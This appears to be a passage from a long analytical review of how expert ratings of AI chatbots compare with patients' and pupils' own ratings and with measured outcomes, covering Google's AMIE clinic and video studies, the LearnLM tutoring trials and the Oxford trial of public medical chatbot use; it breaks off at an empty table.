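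The records also show a limit of the clinicians' ratings. The evaluators rated the accuracy of AMIE's explanations favourably in all 95 consultations where they gave a rating, yet AMIE's list of possible diagnoses missed the final diagnosis in ten of the 98 cases. An explanation can be accurate in what it covers and still omit the right diagnosis, so the conversation ratings alone would not reveal these misses.

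The clinician evaluators found weaknesses that patients could not see. After each chat, AMIE wrote a plan for tests and treatment, which the researchers kept from patients and their doctors. The evaluators compared it with the treating clinician's plan without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in safety, but gave the treating clinicians' plans the top score more often for practicality (91 cases against AMIE's 73) and cost-effectiveness (86 against 66). The treating clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read the medical records as well as AMIE's transcript.

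### Why patients gave lower ratings

The wording of the forms probably explains part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it. Clinicians could give AMIE full marks for addressing concerns if it looked for them and tried to address them, while the patients' form required it to do this perfectly. The two forms described the top score for welfare in the same way, and both called the top score for building a relationship "excellent", yet clinicians still gave higher ratings than patients on these items.

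Using the median of three clinicians' scores, when each patient's rating counted on its own, also makes the clinicians look more unanimous than they may have been. If each clinician independently has probability *p* of giving the top score, the median is the top score with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). When *p* is 0.85, this is 94%, the share of consultations with the top score for empathy. The true effect is probably smaller, because clinicians who read the same transcript tend to give similar scores.

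More than 20% of patients said they could not rate AMIE, or that the question did not apply, on four items: involvement in treatment decisions, the treatment provided, confidence in AMIE's care and willingness to use it again. That makes sense, because AMIE was supposed to leave treatment to the clinician. But these items come from the General Medical Council questionnaire, which the evaluators did not complete, so the patients' responses to them cannot explain the gap on the items both groups rated.

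The choice of patients cannot easily explain the gap either. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and only 114 patients started a chat. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer, were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and received $25 at first and $50 later. People who volunteer to talk to an AI are probably more favourable to it than those who decline, which would raise the patients' ratings and make the gap smaller. The absence of responses from the nine patients who did not complete the questionnaire after the chat would have the same effect if they were less satisfied than the rest.

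Physicians reading a transcript also miss some of what the patient experienced. Suppose a woman with a headache fears that she has a brain tumour, as her mother did, but never says so. She knows that AMIE missed her main concern, but a physician can't tell that from the transcript. A transcript also doesn't convey the wait for each reply. After 50 consultations, AMIE's replies became so slow that the researchers switched to a faster model. Brodeur and colleagues did not test how much these differences affected the ratings.

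Clinicians may also judge AMIE against a lower standard than patients do. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that evaluators were impressed because they know how often physicians miss parts of a patient's history or interrupt within seconds. A patient is more likely to compare AMIE with a doctor they know and like.

Having to act on information may make even experts more cautious. The treating clinicians completed a survey for 60 of the 98 visits and had read AMIE's material in 44 of those cases. They found it helpful in 75% of the 44 cases but said they trusted it in only 64%. Most of the others were neutral, and only one disagreed.

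### The video study

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026), 15 professional actors played patients in 100 scenarios. They spoke by video to AMIE, which could see and hear them, and to one of ten primary care physicians. The physicians kept their cameras off because AMIE had no face. Twenty other physicians rated the consultations, with the same physician rating every consultation for a given scenario.

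The table converts their five-point ratings to a scale from 0 to 100:

| | AMIE, rated by clinicians | AMIE, rated by actors | Physicians, rated by clinicians | Physicians, rated by actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressing concerns | 88 | 87 | 79 | 81 |
| Checking understanding | 80 | 68 | 69 | 65 |
| Empathy | 82 | 76 | 71 | 69 |
| Welfare | 91 | 85 | 81 | 83 |

Clinicians rated AMIE significantly above the physicians on all four items, while the actors' ratings showed no significant difference on any of them. Clinicians scored AMIE about six points higher on average than the actors did, but the two groups gave the physicians almost the same scores, so the clinicians were not simply more generous. Only one evaluator rated each scenario, so the gap for AMIE can't come from taking a median. The margins of error are roughly three to seven points per score, so the overall pattern is more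 reliable than any single difference.

In the video study, the actors rated AMIE significantly better than the physicians on only two of 26 measures, assessing the patient's condition and explaining it, down from 24 of 26 in 2024. But the clinicians still preferred AMIE on 26 of 36 measures. The video study had fewer scenarios than the 2024 study, so it was somewhat less likely to detect small differences, and the actors could tell AMIE from a physician by its voice.

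Letting physicians speak probably accounts for much of the change, though. In a pilot with 20 scenarios, an automated grader scored consultations against a separate rubric for each case. Physicians' scores rose from 56% by text to 69% by video, and AMIE's rose from 72% to 80%. The pilot is small, but it supports the suspicion that the 2024 design put physicians at a disadvantage.

The groups also noticed different faults. One evaluator pointed out that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right and AMIE had not noticed. Actors complained about awkward silences, which left some wondering whether the connection had failed. They found AMIE thorough and unhurried, but considered human doctors better at making a personal connection. Clinicians scored AMIE at 80 and the physicians at 69 for building a relationship. On the actors' checklist, the physicians scored slightly higher for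 rapport (82% against 81%) and partnership (74% against 66%), although those differences could easily be due to chance.

### Agreement on average and agreement case by case

Two groups can give the same average rating and disagree about which consultations were good. Suppose that clinicians and patients are each satisfied with 90 of 100 consultations:

| | Dissatisfied with the same ten | Dissatisfied with different ones |
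|---|---|---|
| Both satisfied | 90 | 80 |
| Only clinicians dissatisfied | 0 | 10 |
| Only patients dissatisfied | 0 | 10 |
| Both dissatisfied | 10 | 0 |
| Percent agreement | 100% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1 | −0.11 |

A clinic could use physicians' reviews to find its dissatisfied patients in the left-hand column, but the reviews would miss all of them in the right-hand column. The averages are the same in both columns, so the clinic can't tell from them which situation it is in.

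Neither the clinic study nor the video study reports how closely physicians' and patients' ratings matched on individual consultations. Brodeur and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier research that found little correlation between physicians' and patients' views of medical encounters. This is a reason to doubt that the two groups would agree about AMIE, but the earlier research did not examine AMIE's consultations.

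Correlating the clinician evaluators' median scores with the patients' scores would not show whether the two groups agree. All 98 consultations got the same median score for addressing concerns, so no correlation can be calculated for that item. For checking understanding and for welfare, only two consultations fell below the top score. The evaluators' individual scores might vary enough to be useful, especially those for building a relationship. The clinic study doesn't report how often the three evaluators agreed with one another, and that agreement limits how closely their scores could match the patients'.

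### From actors to patients

Real patients mostly rated AMIE favourably, as actors had in earlier AMIE studies, but the patients' ratings were lower. The clinicians' ratings were higher than in the 2024 simulation. A newer model could explain the clinicians' higher ratings, but it makes the patients' lower ratings harder to explain, unless actors rate more generously than people who are ill. The clinic study doesn't show whether patients preferred AMIE to their doctors, because the patients did not rate the doctors on the same questions.

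Real patients were also less predictable than actors. Two had to leave the study because they turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded, rather than with the complaint on their chart. An actor, like a teacher playing a pupil, presents the problem given in the scenario.

Ratings of trust differed the most between the video study and the clinic. Actors in the video study scored AMIE at 87 out of 100 for confidentiality, the same as the physicians, and at 87 for being honest and trustworthy, against 88 for the physicians. The actors were describing invented illnesses, so they had no medical secrets at stake. In the clinic, fewer than half of patients rated AMIE favourably on either question, and in interviews some raised concerns about data privacy.

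## LearnLM: teachers' ratings, pupils' ratings and pupils' learning

In the AMIE clinic study, medical records let researchers check AMIE's diagnoses without relying on anyone's opinion of the chat. For an AI tutor, the equivalent check is whether pupils can later solve problems without help. LearnLM is a family of models that Google adapted from Gemini for tutoring. Google has published experts' ratings of LearnLM's teaching, learners' opinions of it and a classroom trial that measured learning, but each major study used a different version of the model.

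### The turn-by-turn rubric

*Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) compared LearnLM-Tutor, the first version of LearnLM, with a Gemini 1.0 model instructed to act as a tutor. Paid participants chose an educational video and spent 45 minutes discussing it with one of the tutors. Raters with teaching expertise then reviewed the transcripts one tutor message at a time.

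For each message, the raters considered nine teaching "moves". For each move, they first decided whether the tutor should have made it, and then whether it had. Suppose a learner wrongly says that 91 is prime. The tutor should point out the mistake, so a reply of "Good effort, shall we try another?" fails on that move, though it might pass on encouragement. If the learner had made no mistake, the tutor would not be marked down for not correcting one.

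Jurenka and colleagues used the majority verdict and left out messages with fewer than three ratings, which excluded about four in ten. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, varied a great deal between moves:

| Move | LearnLM-Tutor | Gemini 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains concepts | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Promotes engagement | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Identifies successes | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Guides the student towards an answer | 0.32 | 0.32 |
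| Speaks encouragingly | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Identifies mistakes | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Inspires interest | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Identifies the student's goal or prior knowledge | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Monitors motivation | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The raters agreed on the last three moves about as often as they would by chance. All three depend on what the learner knows, wants or feels, which is hard to infer from typed messages. The learners themselves might be better judges of these.

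### Experts and learners on the same conversations

The learners answered seven questions about their tutor. The comparison covers 33 who used Gemini and 27 who used LearnLM-Tutor. They rated LearnLM-Tutor higher on most questions, but only one difference was statistically significant. The table shows which tutor each group favoured:

| Quality | Experts | Learners |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the learner active | LearnLM-Tutor (significant) | Not asked |
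| Confidence about solving similar problems alone | Not asked | LearnLM-Tutor (significant) |
| Pointing out mistakes | LearnLM-Tutor (not significant) | No significant difference |
| Encouragement (experts) or friendliness (learners) | Gemini (not significant) | No significant difference |
| Pointing out successes | Gemini (not significant) | Not asked |

The two patterns are broadly similar, as Jurenka and colleagues say, in that both groups leaned towards LearnLM-Tutor. But the two significant differences in the table concern different qualities, and neither group found a clear difference in how well the tutors pointed out mistakes or encouraged the learner. With groups of 33 and 27, the study was likely to detect only large differences, of roughly 0.7 standard deviations or more. The experts' judgements on mistakes are based on only 24 messages from LearnLM-Tutor and 16 from Gemini.

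Ratings of five successive versions of LearnLM-Tutor are more revealing. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: quality of teaching | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Learners: confidence about solving similar problems alone | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Learners: how good the tutor was overall | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
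| Experts: accuracy | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Learners: how often the tutor seemed correct | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Learners' confidence rose roughly in line with the experts' ratings of the teaching, but their overall opinion of the tutor barely changed. Their sense of whether the tutor was correct did not follow the experts' accuracy ratings, and it fell between the third and fourth versions even though accuracy rose. Five versions are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern fits the view of Jurenka and colleagues that learners can't always judge accuracy. The participants did not take a test afterwards, so their confidence doesn't show how much they learned.

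### Teachers playing pupils

In *LearnLM*, Google's LearnLM Team (2024) evaluated the next version with teaching experts in place of learners. The team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a goal, a type of pupil and an opening message. An expert played the same pupil twice, once with LearnLM and once with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, in random order and without labels. Other experts then read both conversations, rated each tutor on 29 statements and answered five questions about which tutor was better.

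This produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments, with an average of three assessors per pair. Everyone involved had an advanced degree and at least two years' experience as a tutor. (The paper gives two figures for the size of each group, 168 and 186 for the role-players and 228 and 248 for the assessors.)

The assessors preferred LearnLM to all three comparison models. Their average preference strength, which is not a win rate, was 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If 100% means that every assessor called LearnLM "much better", 31% is close to an average verdict of "slightly better".

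The experts who had played the pupils also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but showed no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini or Claude. Both groups of experts had similar qualifications and judged the same conversations, so a lack of expertise can't explain this difference. The role-players gave only one verdict per pair, so their average is less precise. Playing the pupil may also have changed what they cared about. In a sample of their comments, those who preferred LearnLM more often mentioned that it challenged them or held back answers. Those who preferred another model were somewhat more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation. One found LearnLM "a bit patronizing", and another thought it withheld answers from a student who clearly needed them.

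A smaller study in the same paper used people closer to real learners. Eighteen medical students held 290 conversations with LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine physician educators assessed the conversations. The educators consistently preferred LearnLM, while the students had no decisive preference. However, the students' average preference for LearnLM reached 9.9% when they were asked which tutor was more enjoyable, their most favourable question, while the educators' preference was only 6.1% for better teaching. The students' result may have been indecisive mainly because they gave fewer ratings.

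### What a teacher playing a pupil can reveal

A teacher playing a pupil can present difficulties on demand. In one scenario, a bored pupil asks about Yorick's skull in *Hamlet*, then argues and tries to change the subject. Real pupils might rarely do this with two tutors in a row. A teacher can also recognise a wrong explanation that a beginner would accept. The assessors judged that role-players had followed their instructions in 93% of the conversations.

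A teacher playing a pupil already knows the answer. In a programming scenario, the role-player pastes in code that wrongly counts punctuation marks as letters. The role-player knows about this fault from the instructions and has to see whether the tutor helps them notice it. A teacher can therefore judge whether a hint points to the fault, but not whether a beginner would have found it from that hint. Because the teacher follows a script, as AMIE's patient actors did, the conversations are also unlikely to contain misconceptions that nobody anticipated.

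Role-players are also poor evidence of how long pupils would keep going, because they had to continue for at least ten messages, while a bored 14-year-old can stop replying after two. They mostly know the subject already, so there is little learning to measure. The LearnLM Team acknowledges that it is unclear how well high ratings on its rubric translate into better learning.

### The classroom trial

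In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) measured learning directly. Eedi is a British company whose maths platform gives pupils short sets of multiple-choice questions. The trial ran for seven weeks in five secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive a written hint after a mistake and 74 to receive tutoring by text chat. For each tutoring session, the platform chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it.

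The success rates below adjust for pupils' earlier performance:

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the same set right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row shows the best test of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points. Under the statistical model's assumptions, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying between −1.4 and +12.4 points (the 95% credible interval), and LearnLM has a 93.6% chance of being better by some amount. This is encouraging, but LearnLM may have no advantage.

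The true uncertainty may be larger because the comparison uses 704 answers from at most 74 pupils, and the analysis does not appear to account for similarities between one pupil's answers beyond those explained by their earlier performance. Pupils also answered the new question on the same day, so the trial doesn't show whether any learning lasted.

The pupils' opinions added little. Only 27 pupils completed the survey. Those who had tutoring rated its helpfulness at 3.9 out of 5, against 3.6 for those who had hints, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. Yet tutoring had raised the rate of corrected mistakes by more than 25 percentage points. The survey also could not compare LearnLM with human tutors, because pupils in the tutoring group could receive both and the platform did not tell them which they were getting.

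### Approving messages as live expert review

The 17 supervising tutors were all qualified teachers, instructed to revise each draft until they would be happy to send it themselves. Each approval was therefore an expert's judgement of a response, made while a real pupil waited for it. Tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafted messages unchanged, or 76.4% including those in which they edited only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji.

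This kind of review has advantages over reading transcripts, because the tutor is responsible for what the pupil sees and the pupil's next reply may show that a message has failed. But only one tutor judged each message, so agreement between tutors can't be measured. Approving a draft is also less work than rewriting it, especially for a tutor with several pupils waiting, so some approvals may have meant only that a message was good enough.

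Tutors later reviewed the trial's edited messages and found five factual errors, which the LearnLM Team and Eedi report as 0.1% of all drafts. This review would have missed any errors in drafts that supervising tutors approved without editing, so the true rate could be higher.

About 44% of the tutors' edits changed the pace of the conversation, typically to let a pupil move on after getting the right answer. LearnLM kept prompting such pupils to explain their reasoning, and tutors said that some became frustrated and lost interest. In one case, a pupil had chosen the correct option, and the tutor replaced LearnLM's question about why it was correct with a short explanation.

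LearnLM's questioning was also what the tutors praised most, and the 2024 rubrics rewarded asking questions and not giving away answers too quickly. The rubrics included a statement about not withholding information unproductively, but someone reading a transcript may find it hard to tell when a useful question has become an annoying one. Jurenka and colleagues had already made LearnLM-Tutor give answers more readily after feedback that earlier versions asked unnecessary questions.

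### Whether higher ratings mean more learning

The studies don't form a chain from ratings to learning:

| | July 2024 | December 2024 | Classroom trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Who talked to the tutor | Paid learners | Teaching experts | Pupils aged 13 to 15 |
| Subjects | Several | Several | Maths |
| LearnLM's competitors | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human tutors, written hints |

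The last row matters most. Experts preferred LearnLM to other AI models, but the classroom trial included no other model, so it can't show that pupils learn more from the tutor experts prefer. None of the three papers reports whether pupils gained more from the conversations that experts rated more highly. Researchers could use the trial's records to link tutors' approvals to pupils' later answers, but the results would be hard to interpret because tutors fixed the weak messages before pupils read them.

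Qualified teachers found most of LearnLM's messages fit to send, and pupils who received them, along with the corrected ones, did about as well as pupils with human tutors. This supports the weaker claim that the teachers' approvals were not badly mistaken, since we would otherwise expect the pupils to have done worse.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study of other models, comes closer to a direct test. Participants received an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, and were tested before and after. Across 2,383 participants, AI tutors as a group produced gains equivalent to those from human tutors. Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the AI models' lesson plans and practice problems. Some models that ranked low for teaching still matched human tutors on learning gains. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that faster replies helped,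 because in the maths sessions they were associated with more messages from students, more correct practice and larger gains.

This is a reason not to treat expert rankings as forecasts of learning, but it doesn't prove that the rankings are useless. The experts compared lesson plans and problems, not the conversations students had. If most models teach about equally well, even an accurate rating will predict little of the remaining difference.

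How researchers measure learning also matters. In *Launched*, its announcement of a second trial, Eedi said it held the first trial's findings "lightly". The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026) reports the results of the second trial, which Eedi and Google DeepMind ran with 1,179 pupils. Each pupil kept the same kind of help throughout. After a mistake, pupils with human or AI tutors got 56% to 58% of similar questions right, compared with 43% for those with the platform's standard help. But among the 916 pupils who took a standardised maths test before and after the trial, neither kind of tutoring did better than standard help.

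An expert who predicted that the tutoring would help would have been right by the first measure but not the second, although a broad test may miss progress on a few topics, and tutored pupils covered less material. Tutored boys did slightly worse on the standardised test than boys without tutoring. The researchers call this finding tentative, and suggest that some boys may have taken a chat after every mistake as a sign of failure. A teacher reading the transcripts could easily have missed this reaction.

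In September 2026 Eedi began a trial with more than 15,000 pupils in which the AI writes to them directly and humans step in only if a conversation goes wrong. Because humans correct few messages before pupils see them, researchers could ask experts to rate a sample of the transcripts and check whether pupils in the higher-rated conversations learned more.

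## The Oxford trial: good answers, poor results for users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how often good medical answers fail to help the people who ask for them. The first classroom trial of LearnLM could not measure this for tutoring, because tutors corrected weak messages before pupils saw them. The Oxford study compared what three models could do alone with what members of the public achieved when they used the same models. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of them said that deciding whether to see a professional was a major reason.

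### The doctors' answer key

Three doctors drafted ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, including irrelevant details. The doctors revised the scenarios until all three agreed on the best action for each, using a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each patient's symptoms, and the researchers merged their lists.

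The doctors wrote an answer key and did not rate any of the models' responses. The trial therefore tests whether models and users reach answers that experts define as correct, but doesn't show how a review panel would have rated the responses. The key is also more clear-cut than most real medicine, because the doctors rewrote the scenarios until they agreed on the answers. HealthBench's physicians could not revise their cases, and they disagreed on more than a fifth of them.

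The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3, and one used Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Participants imagined that they were the patient in a scenario, chose an action and named every condition they thought relevant. Most did this for two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. A participant's list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

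### Results with and without users

Given the complete scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, which implies a success rate between 40% and 50%.

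| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

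GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with participants than it did alone. The rate fell by at least another 31 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers, so in at least roughly three in ten conversations, GPT-4o named a relevant condition but the participant did not list one.

The scoring explains some of the second loss. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and participants listed only 1.33, so participants had fewer chances of a match. Participants also chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct, compared with 34.0% of the models' suggestions.

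Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for identifying conditions better than those for recommending actions. The models alone recommended the wrong action 44% of the time, so a doctor checking their answers to the complete scenarios would have found a serious problem before any user was involved.

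Participants' opinions would have been a poor guide to how well the models helped them. In a survey Bean and colleagues ran afterwards, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. Yet they had done worse than the control group at identifying conditions and no better at choosing an action. The other two models made no significant difference to people's willingness to recommend language models.

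### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why so much accuracy was lost, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the model suggested indigestion. The scenario gave both details, but the participant probably didn't know they mattered.

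The models also gave misleading replies. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused too much on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model recommended calling part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, although all the participants lived in the UK.

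Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reports that GPT-4o told one of them to rest in a dark room and consider a painkiller. The other added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. Sudden onset is an important warning sign, which partly justifies the different answers, but the first participant's symptoms were worrying enough that GPT-4o should have asked how the headache began.

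Even when the model made a good suggestion, the participant had to recognise it among the others. Two participants seem to have judged the advice as if it came from a person, and one said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model discussed. Some did better, including one who redirected Llama 3 when it misread the symptoms of renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, and then reached a correct conclusion.

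### Exam questions and simulated users

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with exam questions because exams are much cheaper than a trial. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. They compared exam scores with participants' results for each pairing of the three models with the ten scenarios. The exam score was higher than participants' results for conditions in all 30 pairs, and for actions in 26. In several pairs, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues describe the two sets of scores as largely uncorrelated.

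They also replaced the participants with a language model. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read the scenario and consulted one of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and the right action in 57.3%, much better than real people. Their results also varied far less. For 26 of the 30 pairs of scenario and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

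A simulation that is too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios real people would find hard. To check this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting participants' accuracy on each scenario from simulated users' accuracy. The table shows the slopes:

| Model consulted | Slope for actions | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
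| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A slope of 0.33 means that where simulated users did 10 points better, real participants did about 3 points better. The slope can be low even when the correlation is high. For example, if real participants scored 30% on five scenarios and 70% on the other five, and simulated users scored 0% and 100% respectively, the slope would be only 0.4, even though the simulation had separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. Because simulated scores for actions were nearly all 0% or 100%, the simulation may have been a better guide to actions than the slopes suggest.

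That defence does not work for conditions, because a slope near zero means that the researchers learned almost nothing from the simulation. The margins of error are wide, with only ten scenarios per model, but a developer would need much better evidence than this to replace people with simulated users.

One likely reason for the failure is that GPT-4o can identify which symptoms matter, and telling it to forget its medical knowledge probably doesn't stop it from mentioning them. Training a simulator on real conversations might help, but *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that the choice of training data changes both how simulated users behave and what researchers conclude about the assistant.

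### Objections to the trial

Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford network that evaluates medical AI, objected in the same news report that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently than about their own health. This could change the results in either direction. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts without reading a description, but may be too frightened to explain it clearly. Bean and colleagues reply that they used written scenarios to limit the risk to participants, and accept that these leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. They recommend moving to more realistic tests once models succeed with scenarios.

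OpenAI objected that the trial used an old model. A spokesperson told The Star that the models in ChatGPT had become significantly better at health questions and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit.

Better medical knowledge alone could not have helped the models identify conditions much better, since they already named a relevant one in 94.9% of the complete scenarios. Asking better questions could help much more. The advice on what to do also had plenty of room for improvement. Pulse Today reports that a later product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in a separate study. OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

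The control group was also hard to beat. Most people in it used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, and many ended up on the National Health Service (NHS) website. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results at the time. No group had to manage without help, so the trial doesn't show that a chatbot is worse than no help at all. Search was a fair comparison because people would otherwise have used it, but a chatbot might compare better in a country without a free and reliable health website.

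People also disagree about who should fix the problem. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026), the chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning argues for teaching the public how to use chatbots. Bean thinks that the burden should not necessarily fall on users and that chatbots should ask questions as doctors do.

### Later studies with real patients

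Google has since tested Bean's suggestion. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms of their own. The app randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of instructions for the model. One set let the user lead the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does, and the other four made the model ask follow-up questions to gather more information.

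Some participants later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and clinicians checked 517 of these against the model's five most likely diagnoses. The four versions in which the model led the questioning were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. Versions based on standard medical questions listed the reported diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and versions that chose their own questions did so in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues likewise found high diagnostic accuracy with real patients in the AMIE clinic study, where the model also led the interview.

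This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover much of the information that untrained users leave out. But Breda and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's list, not whether users understood it or chose the right kind of care. In the Oxford trial, at least as much accuracy was lost after the model made its suggestions as before, and asking users more questions may do little to prevent the later loss.

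People don't seem to mind the extra questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 people discuss their own health questions with an ordinary version of Gemini and with one that asked for context first. Participants found the second more helpful and better tailored to them. These ratings suggest that a model can question users thoroughly and still satisfy them, though they don't show that its answers were more accurate.

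A third Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reported both expert and patient ratings. It analysed conversations from 802 adults who wanted to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some used a chatbot that led them through the preparation step by step, and others used the same model with minimal instructions. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, against 50.6% of the others. Among patients, 73.8% felt prepared after the structured version and 57.0% after the other. Both sets of ratings therefore favoured the structured version.

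For individual conversations, however, Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between clinicians' scores and patients' scores. Their conclusion that the two measure independent things goes too far. They tested the correlations against a threshold of 0.30, so they could easily have missed weaker correlations. Only one clinician rated each conversation, and more than 93% of conversations got good marks for safety, which left little variation in the safety scores to correlate with patients' scores.

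Neither Tan and colleagues nor Breda and colleagues included a group that used only ordinary search, so their results can't overturn the Oxford trial's comparison with its control group. Tan and colleagues asked patients about their appointments two weeks later, but only 59 of those who replied had seen a clinician. About 70% of patients in each group said they had raised the topics they prepared.

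### What experts could learn from real conversations

Most expert review of medical chatbots starts from a prepared question or case. HealthBench's physician rubrics, for example, grade the next reply in a fixed conversation, so the model has no chance to change what the user has said by asking questions earlier. Such review misses what *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the "preformulation gap", the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first description and one that a clinician could use. A panel reading the models' answers to Oxford's complete scenarios would have caught many wrong actions but would not have seen this gap.

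A panel reading real users' conversations would have quickly noticed the incomplete first messages. If about half of first messages are incomplete, as in the Oxford sample, a panel that reads five conversations has roughly a 97% chance of seeing at least one. A doctor would also recognise that the model had never asked where the pain was.

Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, tried this kind of review on 12 conversations from the trial. Two experts rated the conversations with a method designed to assess how medical school applicants talk to patients. The experts did not know which model had written the replies or whether the participant had chosen correctly. They found the models polite but poor at organising a conversation, with few targeted questions. In one conversation, a model replied to someone with stomach pain and vomiting that the symptoms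 would probably pass, then called them a cause for concern. When the person asked how urgent it was, the model replied that it could not find any relevant information.

The experts' initial ratings were fairly similar (Kendall's tau averaged 0.75), although when a model failed to reply, one saw a technical fault and the other saw hostility. The technical explanation seems more likely, because the trial had software problems that forced Bean and colleagues to replace 98 participants. Amelung and colleagues chose the longest conversations from only two scenarios, so their review can't show how common each fault was or whether better-rated conversations led to better decisions.

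Reading conversations still leaves out what the user decides afterwards. The table shows which problems each kind of review could reveal:

| What the experts read | Missing information | Misleading replies | Good advice not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
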